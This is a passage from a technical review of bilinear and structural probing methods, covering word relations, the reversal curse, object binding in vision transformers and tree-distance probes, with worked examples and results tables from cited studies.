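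A purely bilinear score has no term that depends on only one of the two words. Adding u·hᵢ + v·hⱼ supplies such terms, as does appending a constant 1 to both vectors and enlarging A. When choosing a head for word i, u·hᵢ cancels because it is the same for every candidate, but v·hⱼ makes some words, such as main verbs, more likely to be chosen as heads for every other word.

### Matching two projected codes

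A matrix of rank r factors as A = UᵀV, where U and V are r × d. The score becomes (Uhᵢ)·(Vhⱼ), the inner product of r numbers that U extracts from the first token and r numbers that V extracts from the second. It is high when the two lists match. In the agreement example, r is 1, and U and V extract the grammatical number of the subject and the verb. At d = 768, rank 16 reduces the 589,824 weights of a full A to 24,576.

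Attention in a language model uses the same form. Each attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens, computes a query W_Q hᵢ from one token and a key W_K hⱼ from another. The inner product of the query and key, divided by a constant, determines how much the first token draws on the second. Many models also rotate the query and key according to their positions, so the matrix between hᵢ and hⱼ depends on the distance between the tokens. If a low-rank bilinear probe succeeds, an attention head could in principle make the same comparison, but the probe's success doesn't show that any head does.

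Swapping the tokens is equivalent to transposing A, since hᵢᵀAhⱼ = hⱼᵀAᵀhᵢ. If A is symmetric, the order of the tokens makes no difference, which suits a relation such as "has the same number as". A directed relation such as "is the head of" needs an asymmetric matrix. Using the same projection for both tokens, U = V, makes A symmetric, as does restricting A to be diagonal. Hakami, Bollegala and Hayashi (2017), in *Why PairDiff works?*, note this limitation in DistMult, which uses diagonal matrices to represent databases of facts.

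Projecting the two tokens with different matrices before multiplying them coordinate by coordinate removes the limitation. In work on the order of events in time, *Event Interaction in Low-Rank Bottlenecks for Temporal Relation Extraction* (2026) multiplies two projected event representations this way and proves that a linear layer on top of the products can compute a weighted sum of the diagonal bilinear terms.

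### With one token fixed, the probe is linear

Setting w = Aᵀhᵢ turns the bilinear score into w·hⱼ, a linear probe on the second token whose weights depend on the first. In the agreement example, "dogs" gives the weights (0, 0.9) and "dog" gives (0, −0.8). Both sets of weights use only the verb's second coordinate, which encodes its number, and the subject determines which sign of that coordinate counts as a match.

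When a bilinear probe succeeds, both tokens must therefore carry linearly readable codes that match each other. Its success is no evidence of a nonlinear code inside either token, because the nonlinearity is in the comparison between them. Suppose the model stored a verb's number only as the product of two coordinates, positive for plural and negative for singular. No linear probe could read the number from the verb, as the XOR example showed. A bilinear probe would also fail, because it applies a linear probe to the verb for each subject, and changing the subject only changes which linear probe it applies.

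Experiments on how models track several entities at once have found codes that could play this role. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) finds that models use vectors from a continuous subspace to mark which attribute belongs to which entity. Subtracting those vectors reduced accuracy to chance. Models confused nearby vectors but reliably distinguished distant ones, and the paper speculates that attention heads compare them. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), two directions were enough to show how attributes are arranged. Attributes of the same entity cluster along one, and attributes in the same relation line up along the other.

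Whether a bilinear probe can match such codes depends on how they are arranged. If three entities had codes 1, 2 and 3 along a straight line, the probe's score for a given first token would rise or fall steadily along that line, so entity 2 could never score highest. With two or more dimensions, the codes can lie on a curve, such as a circle, and each can score highest for some first token.

### Translations and linear maps between tokens

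Other relational probes predict the second vector from the first and measure the distance between the prediction and each candidate. A *translational* probe adds a fixed vector v to hᵢ, as when "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen". A *linear relational* probe applies a matrix and a shift, Whᵢ + b. Expanding the squared distances shows how both relate to the bilinear score. In the table, a higher value means a better candidate hⱼ. The table omits terms that are the same for all candidates because they don't affect the ranking.

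| Probe | What ranks the candidates | Interaction | Weights at d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | v·hⱼ | none | 768 |
| Cosine (vectors of length 1) | hᵢ·hⱼ | fixed | 0 |
| Translational | hᵢ·hⱼ + v·hⱼ − ½‖hⱼ‖² | fixed | 768 |
| Linear relational | hᵢᵀWᵀhⱼ + b·hⱼ − ½‖hⱼ‖² | learned | 590,592 |
| Bilinear | hᵢᵀAhⱼ | learned | 589,824 |
| Bilinear, rank 16 | (Uhᵢ)·(Vhⱼ) | learned | 24,576 |

For vectors of equal length, a translational probe scores a pair by cosine similarity plus an additive term. It can learn which words are likely candidates but not how to compare them with the first word. A linear relational probe learns that comparison too. When it ranks candidates of equal length by distance, it is a bilinear probe with one extra linear term, so any difference between its results and those of a standard bilinear probe would come mainly from how the two were trained.

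Hakami and colleagues argue that the vector difference is often enough for comparing the relations in two pairs of words. They prove that if the coordinates are standardised and uncorrelated, a bilinear term has no effect on the expected loss, so any penalty on its weights will remove it. However, the proof also assumes that different coordinates are uncorrelated *between* the two words of a related pair. In the agreement example, the subject's first coordinate and the verb's second have the same sign in every pair that agrees, so the theorem does not cover the kind of matching code that a bilinear probe is meant to find.

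### Family relations and the reversal curse

A language model that has learned "A is the parent of B" often cannot infer that B is the child of A. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this failure, the *reversal curse*, in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, using 27 small language models trained from scratch. The training text described 1,000 invented families of ten people each, using eight relations such as "husband" and "daughter". It left out every "father" and "mother" fact for half of the families, and the models were tested on whether they could infer these from the remaining facts. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. None could reliably infer the missing facts with weight decay below 1.0, but some did so almost perfectly with stronger weight decay.

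Kim and colleagues then probed one model that scored below 40% on the missing facts and one that scored above 98%. The bilinear probe had a separate 896 × 896 matrix for each relation. They fitted the probe by least squares, with a penalty on large weights, to give 1 for true pairs and 0 for false ones. They trained it on pairs among 1,250 people from 125 families and tested it on 125 other families. A probe that identified the right family and relation but did not use the subject would be right one time in three.

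In the model that generalised, the bilinear probe's accuracy rose sharply in layers 6 to 9 of 12 and peaked above 95%, while that of the translational and linear relational probes stayed near or below one third. In the other model, all three probes did poorly at every layer.

The training text contained the complete facts about every family in the probe's test set, and both models had learned them. The probe's failure on the second model therefore shows only that the hidden states for the two people did not contain those facts in a form a bilinear score could use. In the first model, the probe succeeded on families it had not been trained on, so it may have worked by matching family names and pairing positions in the family tree.

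The size of the bilinear probe's lead over the other two is harder to interpret, because the three differed in more than their function class. The bilinear probe had 802,816 weights per relation and was trained on both true and false pairs. The translational probe was the average difference between the vectors in true pairs. Kim and colleagues did not train the linear relational probe either, but computed its matrix from the model's own derivatives, averaged over ten facts. Its target was a state in the final layer instead of the object's vector in the same layer. Averaging over 500 facts did not help. The comparison is good evidence against a fixed shift, but a linear map trained on the same vectors and pairs as the bilinear probe might have done as well.

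The translational probe did work for "husband" and "wife". It failed on "father" because two siblings have the same father, so adding the same shift to each sibling's vector could give the father's vector only if the siblings' vectors were identical. This doesn't explain why it failed on "brother" and "sister", because nobody in these families has more than one sibling.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether transposing a fitted matrix gives the inverse relation and whether multiplying two matrices gives the composed relation. In the model that generalised, the transpose of the "husband" matrix identified wives accurately, and products of matrices identified composed relations, such as the mother's husband for "father". The transpose test adds little, because scoring (B, A) with the transposed matrix gives exactly the score of (A, B) with the original. If the original separates true pairs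 from false ones, so must its transpose. Composition is a stronger test. If every person's vector were one-hot, each matrix would be a lookup table and multiplying two of them would chain the lookups. With arbitrary vectors, the product can fail even when each matrix is accurate by itself, so success is evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

When Kim and colleagues changed one "husband" fact by fine-tuning, models with higher peak bilinear probe accuracy were better at updating the facts that follow from it (R² = 0.939). Part of this correlation may reflect the split between models that generalised and models that did not. The researchers suggest that particular attention heads produce the bilinear pattern, but they did not intervene on any heads. They also leave open whether large pretrained models have the same structure.

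### Word relations in pretrained models

Results on pretrained models are much weaker. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained a bilinear probe to distinguish six relations between nouns, with unrelated pairs as a seventh class. Each class has its own matrix, and a softmax converts the seven scores into probabilities. They call the probe linear because, for a given target word, its boundaries between the possible second words are flat.

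The nouns came from a collection of English text with hand-labelled word senses. No word form from the test pairs occurred in the training pairs, and the two words of a pair never came from the same sentence. Word overlap between training and test pairs can raise a probe's score. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier study of BERT in which a single-hidden-layer probe for broader terms scored above 0.90 when training had included one word of the test pair, and below 0.60 when it had included neither.

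To remove the effect of the label distribution, they also trained each probe on random vectors of the same size and subtracted the score it got on them. The table shows the resulting F1 scores for the final layer of the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B and for fastText. The last column is a similarly corrected score for direction, based on how often the probe predicts the right relation and also predicts its reverse when the words are swapped.

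| Relation of the pair | Pairs of word senses | fastText F1 | LLaMA F1 | LLaMA direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy (broader term) | 3,571 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Hyponymy (narrower term) | 3,573 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Holonymy (whole) | 353 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Meronymy (part) | 354 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Synonymy | 1,637 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Antonymy | 137 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
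| Unrelated | 500,000 | 0.36 | 0.46 | – |

LLaMA averaged 0.24 over the seven classes, the masked language model ModernBERT 0.20, fastText 0.16 and the diffusion language model LLaDA 0.15. All four did best on unrelated pairs. Similarity between the two words' vectors might explain much of that. Subtracting the score of random vectors doesn't rule this out, because random vectors for related words are no more similar than those for unrelated words. A cosine baseline would show how much the learned matrices add.

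Cao and colleagues also removed information from the vectors, which gave some indication of what the codes contain. For hypernymy, hiding the word lowered LLaMA's score by 0.17 on average, while disrupting the context lowered it by 0.06. ModernBERT relied somewhat more on context, as its score fell by 0.11 when the word was hidden and by 0.15 when the context was disrupted. In another test, they trained only on direct pairs, such as "robin" and "bird", and tested on indirect ones, such as "robin" and "animal". LLaMA's corrected score fell as the number of steps between the words grew, and was below zero for hypernymy and hyponymy at nine steps.

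Cao and colleagues take the weak results, especially on synonyms, as possible evidence against the view that word meaning can be learned from patterns of use alone. But the probe may partly explain the weak results, because each relation's matrix has 16.8 million weights at 4,096 dimensions, while the data contain only 137 pairs of senses for antonyms.

Similarly, a low direction score partly reflects how the probe was set up. The probe learns separate matrices for hypernymy and hyponymy, though each should be the transpose of the other. If the probe enforced this, did the same for wholes and parts, and used symmetric matrices for the other three classes, swapping two words would always change the predicted relation to its inverse. Every correctly labelled pair would then pass the direction test, whatever the representation.

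### A bilinear probe for analogies

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, use a bilinear probe to support a different account of how a model represents relations. They trained small models on two groups of entities with the same pattern of relations, and tested whether a model could find an entity's counterpart in the other group. Their main finding is that the model reaches the counterpart by translation, adding a learned vector f to the entity's vector. In an appendix, they trained a bilinear probe on the entity vectors to predict whether two entities stand in a given relation, and it reached 81.1% accuracy.

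That number means little by itself. The paper's default setting has 20 entities with 128-dimensional vectors. If the vectors are linearly independent, some 128 × 128 matrix W reproduces any labelling of their pairs exactly, even a random one. The appendix reports neither a baseline nor a separate set of test pairs.

The appendix also measures how strongly W interacts with f, which connects the bilinear and translational accounts. Moving both entities of a pair to the other group changes their score to

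(eᵢ + f)ᵀW(eⱼ + f) = eᵢᵀWeⱼ + eᵢᵀWf + fᵀWeⱼ + fᵀWf

If W maps f to zero from both sides, the last three terms vanish and the score stays the same, as it should when the two groups have the same relations. A ratio that measures the interaction between W and f fell from 0.624 to 0.108 during training. W therefore depends mostly on directions other than f, which changes an entity's group, so the translation and the bilinear relation are compatible.

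## Probing whether two image patches belong to the same object

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and computes a vector for each patch at every layer. In a photograph of two cars, two patches belong together only if they come from the same car, even if both cars are red. Cognitive scientists call this grouping *object binding*, and some have doubted that a transformer could do it without a dedicated mechanism. A probe for object binding has to detect a relation between two patch vectors, like the word relations in the previous section, except that the order of the vectors never matters.

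Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) compared several probes for whether two patches belong to the same object in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* They used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. Each photograph gave 1,369 patches, and for training they drew 64 of these at random and labelled every pair among them (about 2,000) as same or different. Most pairs come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

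### Five scores for a pair

| Probe | Score | Hypothesis about the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | w·hᵢ + w·hⱼ + b | A weighted sum of features is enough |
| Diagonal | Σₐ dₐ hᵢ[a] hⱼ[a] + b | Particular coordinates hold the information |
| Low-rank | Σₘ sₘ (wₘ·hᵢ)(wₘ·hⱼ) + b, with sₘ = ±1 | The information is spread over many coordinates |
| Class | p·q, from probabilities of object classes | The model only distinguishes kinds of object |
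| Identity | p·q, from probabilities of individual objects | Each patch can be assigned to an object before any comparison |

For the first three, a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. The paper calls the diagonal and low-rank probes quadratic, but each takes two vectors as input, so this report calls them bilinear. The low-rank sum runs over k directions, with k much smaller than d. If the sign sₘ is negative, agreement along direction m lowers the same-object score. If the signs can be chosen freely, the formula can represent any symmetric matrix of rank k or less.

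The last two probes are *pointwise*. They apply a linear map and a softmax to each patch separately, then take the inner product of the resulting probability distributions, p and q. This is the chance that one draw from each distribution gives the same answer. The class probe learns from labels such as "car" or "tree". The identity probe has 100 output slots, and for each training image an algorithm assigns the objects to the best-fitting slots.

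On DINOv2-Large, a model trained without labels to represent different views of an image consistently, the low-rank probe outperformed all the others from the middle layers onward. It peaked at 90.2%, about three quarters of the way through the network. The diagonal probe did worse than the low-rank one but clearly better than the additive one.

### Which comparisons are informative

An additive probe cannot express sameness whatever the representation, for the reason given in the previous section. Its poor result therefore doesn't support Li, Salehi and colleagues' conclusion that the relation is "a quadratic representation". The probe would fail even if the model gave every object its own coordinate, equal to 1 on that object's patches and 0 elsewhere. It can still beat 72.6%, for instance by answering "same" when both patches look like sky, since a photograph rarely contains two skies.

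The diagonal probe is a better comparison because it also multiplies the two vectors. Suppose the sum of the first two coordinates identifies the object, while their difference encodes brightness. The probe then needs the product (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂), which includes the cross terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁. A diagonal probe has no cross terms, so with equal weights it computes x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. This equals half the product it needs plus half of (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂), so brightness counts as much as the object. The low-rank probe's lead therefore suggests that the useful directions combine many coordinates, although it also has about k times as many weights to fit the data with.

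The low-rank probe's lead over the class probe is evidence that the vectors distinguish individual objects as well as kinds of object, because even a perfect class probe would treat patches from two different dogs as the same object. Its lead over the identity probe is harder to interpret. The identity probe's slots must have a consistent meaning across images, while the low-rank probe only requires the codes of two patches to match within one image. The low-rank probe's lead is therefore consistent with the model marking objects with codes that change from image to image.

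But the pointwise probes were also trained with a different loss, to label patches rather than judge pairs. The inner product also gives lower scores when the probes are uncertain. For example, two patches with identical probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) score only 0.34. Some of the pairwise probe's advantage may come from the choice of loss and the use of the inner product.

Testing whether a representation is quadratic requires a target that a linear probe could in principle express. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such a target to probe the single vector that summarises a whole image in DINOv2-Large. Each synthetic image contained 18 objects, and the probe had to determine which of 64 combinations of colour and shape were present. For each combination, it also received the correct answers for those earlier in the list. The model could have stored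 the presence of a red square along one direction, where a linear probe would have found it.

Compared with always giving the more common answer, the linear probe made 37.4% fewer errors, a quadratic probe 63.0% fewer and a four-layer network 64.4% fewer. Huang and colleagues also estimated how much information about the combinations each probe recovered beyond what can be inferred from the lists of colours and shapes. The linear probe recovered 0.8% of it, the quadratic probe 37.9% and the network 42.4%. The linear probe's failure in this experiment is therefore evidence about the representation. The network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but did only slightly better, so products of two coordinates probably account for most of the readable information.

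### Comparing models

Li, Salehi and colleagues also ran the low-rank probe on models trained in other ways. The supervised model learned from image labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learned to fill in hidden patches. The third column shows how much the probe reduces errors compared with always answering "different".

| Model | Best accuracy | Baseline errors removed | Depth of best layer (1 = last) |
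|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

All these models are transformers, so the paper attributes the differences to training. MAE scores lowest, only 3.7 points above the 72.6% baseline.

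MAE does very well on other images, however. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained the same kind of probe on images of two identical blobs a few pixels apart, where guessing is right about half the time. A smaller MAE reached 99.0% and DINOv2-Base 98.7%. When they rotated the patches or rearranged them within each blob, accuracy across the seven models fell to between 81% and 87%. They take this as evidence that the models use the continuity of an outline to group patches. However, the probes had trained only on intact blobs, so part of the drop may be due to unfamiliar images.

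MAE also beats supervised models in a different test on photographs. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, placed pairs of dots on images so that same-object and different-object pairs were equally far apart. People judged 90% of the pairs correctly. A two-layer network given the two concatenated patch vectors reached 91.9% on DINOv3, 89.0% on DINOv2 and 80.7% on MAE, but 70.6% and 72.2% on two supervised transformers.

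The choice of layer may explain much of this reversal. Adeli and colleagues used only the last layer, whereas the supervised model in the table did best at a layer less than halfway through the network. The probes and image pairs also differed. DINO does well in all three studies, so the evidence for its strength is solid, but the ranking of the other models depends on the method used.

### Telling identical objects apart

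The hardest case is two exact copies of an object in one image. Li, Salehi and colleagues prove that a transformer can distinguish them only by position. Two patches with the same pixels and the same position vector produce the same queries, keys and values, and therefore receive the same attention output. All other operations process each patch separately, so the two vectors remain equal at every layer.

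The researchers made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Up to the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe increasingly grouped patches by individual object. In later layers it began to group all the red cars together, and by the last layer it often gave patches from the two identical cars a same-object score near 1. Linear probes for a patch's coordinates also became much less accurate at layer 21 of 24. The researchers suggest that the model uses position to separate objects and then discards it, because its training rewards representations that do not depend on position.

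They also looked for a low-dimensional object code, using four copies of a car, each aligned with the patch grid in the same way. They subtracted the first car's patch vectors from those of the matching patches in the other three. The differences formed three separate clusters, one per car, when plotted along their three main directions of variation. This suggests that all patches of a car share an offset.

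It is weaker evidence that the code is low-dimensional, because the centres of any three clusters lie in a plane, regardless of how many dimensions the vectors have. It also doesn't distinguish an object code from a position code, because each car is shifted from the first by a fixed distance, and that shift could produce a similar offset in every patch. The success of a low-rank probe on thousands of photographs is better evidence that few directions suffice.

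Attention might use such a code, since it also compares pairs of patches by an inner product. Li, Salehi and colleagues correlated the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next and found coefficients of 0.163 and 0.201 in the middle layers, or about 3% and 4% of the variance. Both coefficients come from a single image with two cars and a boat. Nearby patches tend to belong to the same object and may also attend to each other for unrelated reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that the object code guides attention.

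### Shuffling the object code

An intervention gives more direct evidence than a correlation. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, Li, Salehi and colleagues took the part of each vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They then retrained linear classifiers for semantic segmentation, which labels each region by kind, and instance segmentation, which outlines individual objects. The paper reports both scores as percent accuracy.

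| Share of patches shuffled | Semantic score | Instance score | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

The instance segmentation score fell by about 20% and the semantic segmentation score by about 11%, which fits the idea that the shuffled part helps separate individual objects. In the opposite experiment, the researchers used the true outlines to move each patch's code toward its object's average. Moving it halfway raised the semantic score to 44.91 and the instance score to 36.37. Moving it all the way raised the instance score further, to 37.02, but lowered the semantic score to 43.59.

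These results show that the probe's directions contain information useful for segmentation, but not that this information is the object code. A direction that helps to decide whether two patches match can also encode colour, class or position, and shuffling scrambles all of these. A useful control would shuffle the same number of randomly chosen directions, or of directions chosen by a class probe. The researchers acknowledge that they assume a clean split between object code and other features, and that their evidence does not establish a causal link to downstream performance.

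### Binding weakens with distance

A probe that is 90% accurate over all pairs can be much less accurate on some of them. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often probes recognise that two patches belong to the same object at different distances. For DINOv3 on ADE20K, the binding probability on the largest objects fell from 0.74 for pairs less than three patches apart to 0.50 for pairs more than 22 patches apart. At a given distance, object size made little difference.

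Singal fitted the formula a·exp(−d/λ) + c, where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls and c is the floor it approaches. On COCO, another collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and the floor was about 0.43. CLIP gave a similar curve. MAE's AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, so there was no curve to measure. The MAE test used only one layer and one probe.

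The fall with distance helps explain why large objects are difficult. Accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches but 61.6% for those of 64 or more, which contain many distant pairs. As measured by these probes, the patches of a large object are therefore only loosely bound together.

The probes also correctly rejected patch pairs from two different objects less often when the objects belonged to the same class. The difference was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. It stayed between 12 and 14 points after Singal matched the pairs by distance or object size. A classifier that used only cosine similarity had smaller gaps, of 4.8 and 6.0 points.

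Singal concludes that the trained probe detects a relation beyond raw similarity, and links the class effect to the floor. The gap alone is not enough to support that conclusion. A poor classifier may reject both kinds of pair at similar rates, in which case its gap is small because it does badly on the easy pairs. The floor also needs to be compared with the probability the probe gives to patches of *different* objects at the same distance. If that probability is also 0.43, the floor is not evidence of binding.

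### What agreement between probe families rules out

A probe's result depends on the representation, the function class, the training loss and the examples. Singal tested the effect of the function class by comparing three probes while keeping the rest fixed. The probe called linear is linear in the products of the two patches' matching coordinates, so it is the diagonal probe from the table of scores above, not an additive one. The fall in binding probability is the value for pairs less than 4 patches apart minus the value for pairs more than 15 apart, for objects of similar size.

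| Probe | Input to the probe | Fall in DINOv2 | Fall in DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | All products of two coordinates | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Elementwise product | Products of matching coordinates | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Two-layer network | Products and absolute differences of matching coordinates | 0.36 | 0.44 |

All six combinations show a fall, and the exponential formula fits each well (R² of at least 0.92), so the fall cannot come from a quirk of one probe family. For example, if it came from the diagonal probe's inability to combine coordinates, it should disappear with the bilinear probe, which can combine them.

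The size of the fall, however, depends on the probe. In DINOv3 the fall is more than twice as large with the network as with the bilinear probe, while in DINOv2 the bilinear probe has the largest fall of the three. A single probe's result therefore cannot measure how far binding extends in the model. Subtracting a constant would not correct for the choice of probe, because the order of the probes differs between the two models.

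Singal goes further and treats the existence of the fall as a property of the representation. But the three probes were also trained on the same pairs, which Singal balanced by label and not by distance. Nearby patches are more likely to belong to the same object, so a probe that can decode position from the vectors can reduce its training loss by predicting "same object" more often for nearby pairs, whatever its function class.

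Bayes' rule shows how this could produce a fall. Suppose the contents of two patches are three times as likely if the patches share an object as if they don't, regardless of distance. If 80% of nearby training pairs are "same", the odds for a nearby pair are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. If only 20% of distant training pairs are "same", the odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to 1, a probability of 0.43. The predicted probability of every well-trained probe would therefore fall with distance, even though the object information in the representation is equally strong at both distances. With perfect object information the fall would vanish, so a fall does imply that the readable information is incomplete.

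Changing the pairs could settle this, though changing the probe again would not. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) compares only patches from objects of the same category and balances "same" and "different" pairs for each distance and direction between patches. On COCO, proximity alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 before this matching and was at chance after it. With the matched pairs, in the attention heads most sensitive to individual objects, the comparison of queries with keys preserved object membership better, while the values (the content that a head passes on) preserved category better.

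Adeli and colleagues matched distance across their dot pairs, so distance cannot explain the accuracies of around 90% they found for DINOv2 and DINOv3 either. The models therefore encode something about objects beyond proximity. We don't yet know whether that information weakens with distance. Repeating Singal's measurement with probes trained on distance-matched pairs would test this.

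## Structural probes: tree distance as a quadratic form

A probe for object binding makes a yes-or-no prediction about two vectors. For syntax, the target can be graded, because two words can be one, two or many steps apart in the tree of their sentence. *Structural probes* test whether the distances between a language model's word vectors match the number of steps between the words.

### From a tree to distances and back

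A *dependency tree* links every word of a sentence except one, the root, to its head. In "Dogs chased small cats", the root "chased" is the head of "dogs" and "cats", and "cats" is the head of "small". The *tree distance* between two words is the number of links (edges) on the path between them. "Dogs" and "small" are three edges apart, although only one word stands between them in the sentence.

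The tree distances determine which words are joined by an edge, because those are the pairs at distance 1. They don't determine the direction or type of each edge. A probe's predicted distances are never exact, so researchers compute their *minimum spanning tree*, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to take the pairs from the shortest predicted distance to the longest, adding an edge between each pair unless earlier edges already connect them. The predictions in this table are made up.

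| Pair | True distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| dogs, chased | 1 | 0.8 |
| small, cats | 1 | 0.9 |
| chased, small | 2 | 1.2 |
| chased, cats | 1 | 1.3 |
| dogs, small | 3 | 2.1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2.4 |

The first three pairs connect all four words, so the predicted tree wrongly links "chased" to "small" instead of "cats". *UUAS*, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the percentage of true edges that appear in the predicted tree. Here it is two out of three, or 67%.

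*DSpr*, short for distance Spearman, also accounts for the longer distances. For each word, it compares how the true and predicted distances rank all the other words. For "dogs", the true order from nearest to farthest is "chased", "cats", "small" and the predicted order is "chased", "small", "cats", which gives a Spearman rank correlation of 0.5. The final score averages these correlations over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

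### Hewitt and Manning's probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced the probe and both uses of its distances. It multiplies each word's representation by a k × d matrix B and takes the squared distance between the results:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training fits a single B for all sentences by minimising the absolute difference between the predicted distance and the tree distance. The loss for each sentence is the sum of these differences over all pairs of words, divided by the square of the sentence's length so that long sentences do not dominate.

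The trees came from the Penn Treebank. As baselines, Hewitt and Manning used representations that might help a parser but contain little or no syntax. They also scored a tree that links each word to the next.

| Representation | UUAS | DSpr |
|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
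| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

ELMo's first layer beats the untrained recurrent layer by 17.2 points of UUAS. The two layers are the same size and start from the same word vectors, so the gain comes from what ELMo learned in training. The lead in DSpr is smaller, at 0.10. The trees from the untrained layer were mostly chains of neighbouring words with a few simple deviations, which suggests that word order alone accounts for much of a good DSpr.

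These scores come from square matrices, which allow full rank. When Hewitt and Manning limited k, UUAS stopped improving beyond k = 64 or 128 in ELMo and both sizes of BERT, although the vectors have 768 or 1,024 coordinates. Rank 64 is still a common choice, as in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026). The second paper uses the probe's distances to test a theory of syntax not based on dependency trees.

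A second probe fits ‖Bh‖² to a word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. On layer 16 of BERT-large, it identified the root in 90.1% of sentences. Because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent, depth also gives the direction of each edge, which distance alone does not.

Reviewers pointed out that a bilinear probe could predict each word's head instead. Hewitt and Manning agreed that other probes would parse better, but said they wanted to test the stricter hypothesis that the geometry encodes the distance between *every* pair of words. Distances also make the result depend less on disputed conventions, such as whether a preposition or its noun is the head of a phrase.

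### A linear map with a quadratic output

Writing M for BᵀB, the squared distance expands into three terms:

(hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀM(hᵢ − hⱼ) = hᵢᵀMhᵢ + hⱼᵀMhⱼ − 2hᵢᵀMhⱼ

The first two terms are quadratic forms, each on a single word, and equal the squared lengths of the projected vectors. The third is a bilinear score with a symmetric matrix. For example, if B keeps only the first coordinate, and that coordinate is 2 for one word and −1 for the other, the terms are 4, 1 and 4. They add up to 9, the square of the difference between 2 and −1.

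Papers usually call the probe linear because the map from h to Bh is linear. The probe's output is quadratic, so doubling both vectors quadruples it. A linear score on the difference, w·(hᵢ − hⱼ) + b, fails here, as it did for word relations, because its first term changes sign when the two words swap places but their tree distance stays the same.

The structural probe is still far more restricted than a general quadratic function of two vectors. One matrix M sets all three terms, so training cannot adjust the comparison between two word vectors separately from their lengths. The output is never negative, and it doesn't change if the same vector is added to every word in a sentence, so the probe ignores anything that all the words share, such as a topic. An arbitrary quadratic function could fit the training distances without any of these properties, so a good fit by the structural probe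 is more informative about how the word vectors are arranged.

### Why squared distances suit trees

Hewitt and Manning got better results by fitting squared distances than by fitting plain ones, but left the reason open. Squaring preserves the order of distances, so it affects how B is trained but not the spanning tree or DSpr computed from a fixed B. Coenen, Reif and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019).

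In "Dogs chased cats yesterday", "chased" is the head of the other three words. If plain distances matched the tree, "dogs" and "cats" would each be 1 away from "chased" and 2 away from each other, so "chased" would lie exactly halfway between them. By the same argument, it would lie halfway between "dogs" and "yesterday". "Cats" and "yesterday" would then be at the same point, but their tree distance is 2. In any number of dimensions, plain distances can match a tree exactly only if the tree is an unbranched chain.

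Squared distances avoid the problem if each edge has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others. The root goes at the origin, and every other word goes at its head's position plus the vector for the edge between them. For "Dogs chased small cats", let the vector be (1, 0, 0) for the edge from "chased" to "dogs", (0, 1, 0) for the edge from "chased" to "cats" and (0, 0, 1) for the edge from "cats" to "small". The last four columns give squared distances.

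| Word | Position | dogs | chased | small | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| chased | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| small | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| cats | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

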